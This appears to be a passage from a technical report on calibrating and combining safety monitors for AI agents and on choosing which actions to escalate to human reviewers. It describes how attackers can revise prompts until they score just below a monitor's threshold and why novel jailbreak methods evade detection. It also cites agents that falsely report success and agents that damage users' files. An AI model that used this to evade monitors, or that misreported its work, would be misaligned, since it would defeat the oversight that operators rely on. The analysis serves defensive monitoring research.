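Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and the monitor escalates 80 of them along with 500 harmless ones. Reviewers label only these 580 actions. Their labels include the 500 false alarms but none of the 20 harmful actions the monitor missed, so an operator who adjusts the threshold based on observed errors would keep raising it. If a new attack adds 100 harmful actions with low scores, the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, but the labels look the same. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) notes that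 such selection breaks exchangeability, so the usual conformal guarantee no longer holds for the selected cases.

The standard solution is to also label a random sample of the actions that the monitor let through. With a 2% sample, which takes 188 extra labels, each harmful action found represents about 50. Before the attack, there is a 67% chance that the sample contains none of the 20 missed actions. After the attack, there are 120 missed actions and the chance falls to 9%. Random checks can therefore reveal a large failure fairly quickly, but they give a poor estimate of a small one.

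Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, turn random checks into an online conformal method and name safety monitoring as a use for it. For each case, the method either requests the true label, with a fixed probability that does not depend on the score, or returns a prediction set and never learns whether it was right. If it requests 5% of the labels, each one counts 20 times, which gives a correct estimate on average of how every possible threshold would have performed. For T cases and m possible thresholds, the expected coverage is at least

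β − (2√(ln m) + 1) / T^(1/3)

where β is a level that the operator chooses. With 32 thresholds and a million cases, the method needs about 10,000 labels, and the guarantee is 4.7 percentage points below β. With 8,584 cases, the number of ordinary prompts in one of the tests, it is 23 points below.

Actual coverage was higher than this bound. The test used a classifier that sorted prompts into "safe" and 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy fell from 79% on ordinary prompts to 59% on rewritten ones. The method had labels for about 5% of the prompts and needed somewhat larger sets to reach the same coverage as Gibbs and Candès's method, which had every label. On the rewritten prompts, the sets had to contain an average of three labels to reach about 72% coverage. A set that contains "safe" and two kinds of risk is not much help to an operator deciding whether to block a prompt.

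### Users who react to the monitor

Skalse and colleagues assume that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so an attacker may know the classifier and the method but cannot react to individual decisions. People who rephrase a request after each refusal break this assumption.

Weighting has a similar limit. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard version assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data. But the calibration data determine the threshold, and attackers may respond to that threshold. If an operator lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6 and attackers revise their prompts until they score 0.59, the weights no longer match the traffic. The paper extends the theory to distributions that depend on the calibration data, but an operator would have to know how attackers respond to calculate the weights.

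Gibbs and Candès's bound applies to any sequence, so it holds even when users react to the monitor. But it needs a label for every case, and attackers can influence when the errors occur. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies reactions and missing labels together, for decisions such as loans, where applicants respond to the model and the lender observes repayment only for the loans it grants. It calls training on the accepted cases alone the naive solution.

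### Attack methods missing from the calibration data

Leong's detector responds to any change, so it also raises alarms when familiar kinds of traffic merely become more or less common. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, instead test whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a method that is absent from the calibration data. They calibrate separately on each known source, meaning one attack method used on one model. For a new prompt, they compute a conformal p-value against each source k:

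p_k = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as unusual for source k) / (n_k + 1)

Here n_k is the number of calibration prompts from source k, and a prompt is "unusual" if its activations in the model, reduced to at most 32 dimensions, are far from the source's average. A small p_k is evidence that the prompt did not come from source k. The detector, Persist-3, averages −log p_k over the last ten prompts for each known source and takes the lowest average. It raises an alarm if this minimum is above a limit for three steps in a row.

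The minimum distinguishes a new source from a familiar one. A stream from a known source averages about 1 against that source and might average 4 against another, so the minimum is 1. If a stream from a new source averages 3 and 4, no known source fits the prompts well, and the minimum is 3. An alarm triggered by a bad fit with any single source would go off almost all the time.

Qian and colleagues held out each of 11 attack methods in turn and switched to it halfway through streams of 1,000 prompts. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of these switches, and a second detector, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source, and each raised one in fewer than 1% of streams that switched between known sources. These rates are measured, not guaranteed, because the conformal argument covers only the p-value of a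 single prompt and the researchers chose the alarm limits on validation streams.

The missed methods were mostly those that resemble a known one. Across the 11 methods, the correlation between the detection rate and the distance to the nearest known source was 0.98. Similar activations do not ensure that existing defences against the known method also stop the new one, so a miss could still matter. The streams also consisted entirely of attack prompts. In live traffic, an operator would have to either separate out the attacks first or calibrate on harmless traffic as further known sources. An attack that resembles harmless traffic would then be among the hardest to detect.

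## Using risk estimates to decide what to escalate

Once a monitor has estimated an action's risk, the operator must decide whether to let the action run, block it, or escalate it to a stronger monitor or a person. Escalation takes time and money, so the right choice also depends on how much is at stake and how much harm a review would prevent.

### The cost of a review and the loss it averts

Let p be the probability of harm, L the loss if harm occurs, a the share of that loss that a review would avert, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is c + p(1 − a)L. The review is worthwhile if

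p × a × L > c

Suppose a review costs $5 and always prevents the loss, so a = 1.

| Loss at stake | True risk | Expected loss | Worth a $5 review? | Expected loss if the monitor overstates the risk tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | $1 | no | $10 |
| $50,000 | 0.2% | $100 | yes | $1,000 |

The break-even risk is 1% for the $500 action and 0.01% for the $50,000 action, so no single risk threshold suits both. A monitor that overstates the risk tenfold sends both actions to review.

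An error in the estimated probability matters only if it moves an action across the break-even point. Reviewing the $500 action wastes $4 on average. If the monitor understated the risk of the $50,000 action a hundredfold, the operator would skip the review and lose $95 on average.

Blocking an action without a review also has a cost. If a wrong block costs the user $20, the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × $20, which is below $5 when p is above 75%. The operator should therefore let the $500 action run if the risk is below 1%, escalate it if the risk is between 1% and 75%, and block it above that.

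DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same kind of rule for a language model that must either act on its own prediction or ask a person. A model with calibrated confidence should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − c/L, where c is the loss from asking and L is the loss from an error. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the threshold is 75%. They also prove that a constant bias in the model's confidence raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it more.

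### When only the ranking matters

Suppose that all actions have the same stakes and that reviewers can check exactly 100 of 10,000 actions a day. The operator prevents the most harm by sending them the 100 riskiest. Calibrating the monitor's scores with Platt scaling does not change their order, so the operator would send the same 100 actions and prevent no more harm.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests this kind of selection on AI agents that wrongly report success. A small classifier based on word frequencies flagged the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious, and these contained 72% of the false successes. With the same number of flags, the best language-model judge found only 13%, barely more than the 10% expected from choosing runs at random. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, which may be acceptable when a flag only sends a run to a reviewer.

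The ranking does not show whether 100 reviews a day is the right number. To decide whether to hire another reviewer, the operator needs to know how much harm the next 100 reviews would prevent. Estimating that requires probabilities or a set of labelled cases.

### When the operator needs probabilities

When the stakes differ between actions, the operator has to rank them by expected loss. A 20% risk of losing $50 has an expected loss of $10, and a 0.5% risk of losing $10,000 has an expected loss of $50. If the monitor outputs the square of each probability, the expected losses become $2 and $0.25, and the operator ranks the wrong action first. Halving both probabilities would leave the order unchanged, so some kinds of miscalibration don't affect the ranking even when the stakes differ.

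Combining monitors also requires a common scale. Suppose that 0.1% of actions are harmful and that two monitors each put the risk of an action at 1%. If both are calibrated and their errors are independent, each has multiplied the odds of harm by about ten, so the combined risk is about 9%, whereas averaging the two scores would give 1%. An operator cannot do this calculation if one monitor rates actions from 0 to 10 and nobody has checked how often actions with each rating are harmful.

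When an operator limits total expected harm, the number of actions to escalate depends directly on the probabilities. Suppose the operator accepts an average of one harmful action a day among those that run without review. Of the day's 10,000 actions, 9,000 have a risk of 0.01%, 900 have a risk of 0.1% and 100 have a risk of 5%. The first group has an expected 0.9 harmful actions, so the operator can let all of it through, along with 100 actions from the second group, and has to escalate the remaining 900 of the 10,000. If the monitor overstates every risk tenfold, the operator can let only 1,000 actions through and has to escalate 9,000. The expected numbers can be added whether or not the harms are independent.

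If the cost of a review doubles, the break-even risk for the $500 action rises from 1% to 2%, and an operator with calibrated probabilities can change the threshold immediately. With an uncalibrated score, the operator would have to find the new threshold from labelled cases.

There is little evidence on how much decisions improve in practice. The closest measurement comes from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and comment moderation. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that kind of case, and asked it to act or escalate. At a cost ratio of 4 to 1, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice in 62.0% of cases, and in 78.8% when it was told the costs and could reason first. With the same changes, GPT-5-mini's share rose from 64.7% to 87.1%.

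These gains came from reasoning about costs, not from recalibration. The researchers then trained the Qwen model to calculate the expected cost explicitly. It learned the arithmetic easily and made the right choice almost every time. When they removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its share of right choices fell to about 84%, because the calculation needs a reliable probability.

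A model's estimates of its own accuracy can be close on average but unreliable for particular groups of cases. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates for individual groups were up to 38 percentage points too low or 27 points too high.

### NEXUS: choosing between blocking and asking

*NEXUS*, from July 2026, describes a monitor that checks an agent's whole plan before any step runs. Nine fixed rules and a scan for passwords and other sensitive values look for violations. A logistic regression estimates the plan's risk from nine features, such as its length and whether it deletes anything, and Platt scaling corrects the estimate. The monitor then takes the first action in this list whose condition applies:

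1. Block the plan if it has at least two critical violations.
2. If it has one critical violation, block it at a risk of 0.75 or more, and otherwise ask the user.
3. Ask the user if there is a violation of high severity.
4. Send the plan back for revision if there is a violation of medium severity.
5. Ask the user if the risk is 0.70 or more.
6. Let the plan run.

The developers generated 428 synthetic cases from nine templates. The roughly 6.5-fold fall in ECE from Platt scaling is uncertain because the 128 test cases were spread over 15 bins, with fewer than nine per bin on average. The reported training, validation and test sets also total 491 cases, more than the 428 the developers say they had.

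With the risk score added to the rules, the monitor chose the right one of its four responses for 64.1% of plans, up from 36.7%. All of this gain came from 35 plans that the full monitor correctly blocked and the rules alone would have sent to the user. With or without the score, the monitor flagged 97 of 103 unsafe plans and one of 25 safe ones.

Calibration also cannot explain the gain, because every threshold on the Platt-scaled score has a matching threshold on the raw score that produces the same decisions. The published comparison of the rules with and without a risk score shows that the score is useful, but not that it has to be a probability.

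The thresholds are the same whatever is at stake. If a review costs $5 and always works, a threshold of 0.70 is right when the possible loss is about $7. The rules partly compensate by sending severe violations to the user however low the estimated risk. The test cases could not show whether the thresholds should vary with the stakes. The developers tried 25 combinations of weights for missed harm and unnecessary interventions, and the same thresholds were best every time because the rules alone determined which plans the monitor flagged.

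### Conformal Arbitrage: deferring close choices

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a way to decide when to escalate that doesn't use a probability of harm. A first model, the Primary, scores every option. If the top option outscores every other by more than a set margin, the system takes it. Otherwise the Guardian, a more conservative model or a person, chooses among the options whose scores are within that margin of the top score.

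Conformal risk control sets the gap using a few hundred past cases. It guarantees that the average loss, compared with letting the Guardian choose every time, stays below a chosen level for new cases like the past ones. The guarantee still holds if the Primary is overconfident, because the method sets a larger gap. But if the Guardian makes a harmful choice, the Primary can make the same choice with no measured loss.

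The first test used 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the Primary and the larger GPT-4.1 as the Guardian.

| Policy | Accuracy | Questions sent to the Guardian | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 55.9% | 0% | $0.03 |
| Allowed loss of 25 points | 62.1% | 28% | $0.19 |
| Allowed loss of 10 points | 76.6% | 62% | $0.41 |
| Allowed loss of 5 points | 80.6% | 79% | $0.52 |
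| Guardian alone | 83.3% | 100% | $0.62 |

With an allowed loss of 10 points, the system was 3.1 points more accurate than one that spent the same amount sending questions to the Guardian at random, but with an allowed loss of 25 points, it was 1.1 points less accurate.

The safety test used 3,552 prompts with two replies each, selected because helpfulness and safety conflicted. The Primary rated only helpfulness. The Guardian was a rule that picked the reply humans had labeled less severe, on a scale from 0 to 3. In live use, nobody would have these labels before a review.

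The Primary alone chose replies that were on average 0.676 points more severe than the safer option. With a limit of 0.30, this fell to 0.245, but the Guardian had to decide 72% of the cases. Sending cases to the Guardian at random would have reached the same severity with about 64%. Selecting cases by the gap preserved more helpfulness, since the system chose the more helpful reply in 32.5% of cases, 3.7 percentage points more than random selection at equal severity. But random selection would have reduced harm more per review, which matters if the Guardian is a person with little time. This is plausible because a small gap means that two replies are about equally helpful, which is weak evidence of how dangerous either is.

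### Cheap monitors in front of costly ones

A second monitor can only help if its output might change the decision. With the thresholds of 1% and 75% from the example above, it would add little for an action whose risk is clearly 0.001% or 99%.

McKenzie and colleagues apply a similar idea to their activation probes for high-stakes requests. The probe scores every request, and those with scores closest to the median also go to a language model. Their final score is the average of the two monitors' scores, while other requests keep the probe's score. The probe uses about a millionth as much computation as a medium-sized language model.

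For most of the language models tested, this cascade either ranked requests better than each monitor alone with the same compute, or matched the language model with one-third to one-half of the compute. Sending 40% of requests to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters worked as well as sending it all of them. The cascade did not outperform the best language model, which had 70 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that model detected 55% of high-stakes requests, and the best probe detected 43%.

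McKenzie and colleagues chose the median because the probes were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not mark the most uncertain requests. This worked in a test where half of the requests were high-stakes. If only one in 1,000 were, nearly all the requests around the median would be harmless, and those with the highest scores would never reach the language model. The researchers do not recommend this selection rule for live systems. Averaging the scores also assumes they are on comparable scales, but the probes' scores were mostly lower than the observed share of high-stakes requests.

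Claude Code's auto mode instead sends every action that its first stage flags to the second. Anthropic reports that the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage changes these figures to the 0.4% and 17% given earlier. The second stage can clear a wrongly flagged action, but it never checks the dangerous actions that the first stage missed.

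Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the costs of both errors and the base rate of dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 780 wrong blocks for every additional dangerous action it lets through. Suppose a wrong block costs $1 because the agent has to find another way. The second stage then saves money if a dangerous action costs less than about $780 on average.

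The saving in computation is easier to calculate. According to *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a screen saves computation if it uses less per case than a full review does, multiplied by the share of cases that skip the full review. On Anthropic's harmless traffic, the first stage flags 8.5% of actions, so it saves computation if it uses less than 91.5% as much as the second stage. This condition does not count the harm from errors that the screen lets through.

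### When the risk is a range

Some methods give only a range or an upper bound, such as DeepMind's worst-case risk of a data leak. An operator can apply the cost rule to the upper end. If the range contains the true risk, the operator will never skip a worthwhile review but may do many unnecessary ones.

Suppose a failure of a redaction tool would cost $500 and a review costs $5, so a review is worthwhile when the risk of failure is above 1%. If the tool has had no failures in 100 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 2.95%. An operator who uses that bound as the risk estimate would review every use, even if the tool never fails. At 1,000 uses a day, the reviews would cost $5,000 a day. It takes 299 tests without a failure to bring the bound down to 1%. If a failure would cost $50,000, the break-even risk is 0.01%, and the operator would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.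 Running more tests may be much cheaper than reviewing every use.

A less cautious rule limits the largest possible mistake in either direction. For a risk between l and u, an unnecessary review wastes at most c − lL, and a skipped review costs at most uL − c. The second figure is larger when

(l + u)/2 × L > c

so the operator compares the midpoint of the range with the break-even risk. For a range from 0% to 1.5% and a loss of $500, the upper end leads to a review and the midpoint does not. The midpoint rule accepts some worthwhile reviews being skipped, which may be unacceptable for severe or irreversible harm.

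Upper bounds are also a poor way to rank cases when reviewers are short of time. One action's risk may be between 0% and 10%, and another's between 6% and 8%. Ranking by upper bound puts the first action ahead because less is known about it, although the second may well be more dangerous. A quick check that narrows the first action's range could be more useful than a full review. The same ranking problem can occur when the range comes from disagreement among the models in an ensemble.

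### What reviewers catch

The calculations so far assume that a review always works. Anthropic tested this assumption in a study published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

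In the example with $50,000 at stake and a 0.2% risk, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions averts an expected loss of $13.60, which still justifies a $5 review. A reviewer who catches 5% averts an expected $5, so the review only breaks even. A stronger monitor that catches 89% would avert $89.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The reported comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many harmless ones the testers or auto mode would have rejected. But Claude Code's actual users approve 97% of requests for single actions. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so people may review more carefully when they get fewer, more informative requests.

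Reports of damage by agents support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request was uninformative; for example, it showed a command but not which files the command would change. A useful request from the coding agent to delete shared branches would list the branches and who last worked on them.

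If reviewers get worse as they review more, escalating everything can be less safe than escalating only some actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent, about two-thirds of them dangerous. The simulated reviewer makes no errors up to a set number of reviews. After that, its chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

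| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows from the assumed decline, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real reviewers. Anthropic's testers also got worse over a session, but they started out performing far worse than the simulation's perfect reviewer.

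Reviewers tire, so the cost of a review includes its effect on later ones. Suppose each additional review lowers the reviewer's chance of catching harm by 0.1 percentage points in each of the next 50 cases, and each of those cases has an expected loss of $100. The review then costs another 0.001 × 50 × $100 = $5, which doubles its cost. An operator with too many cases can raise the assumed cost of a review until reviewers have time for all the escalated cases. If some reviews take longer, the operator should rank cases by the expected loss averted per minute of review.

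To use such a rule, the operator has to measure how many errors reviewers catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known errors into the stream of approval requests and recording how many the reviewers find. It also recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that maximum, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.
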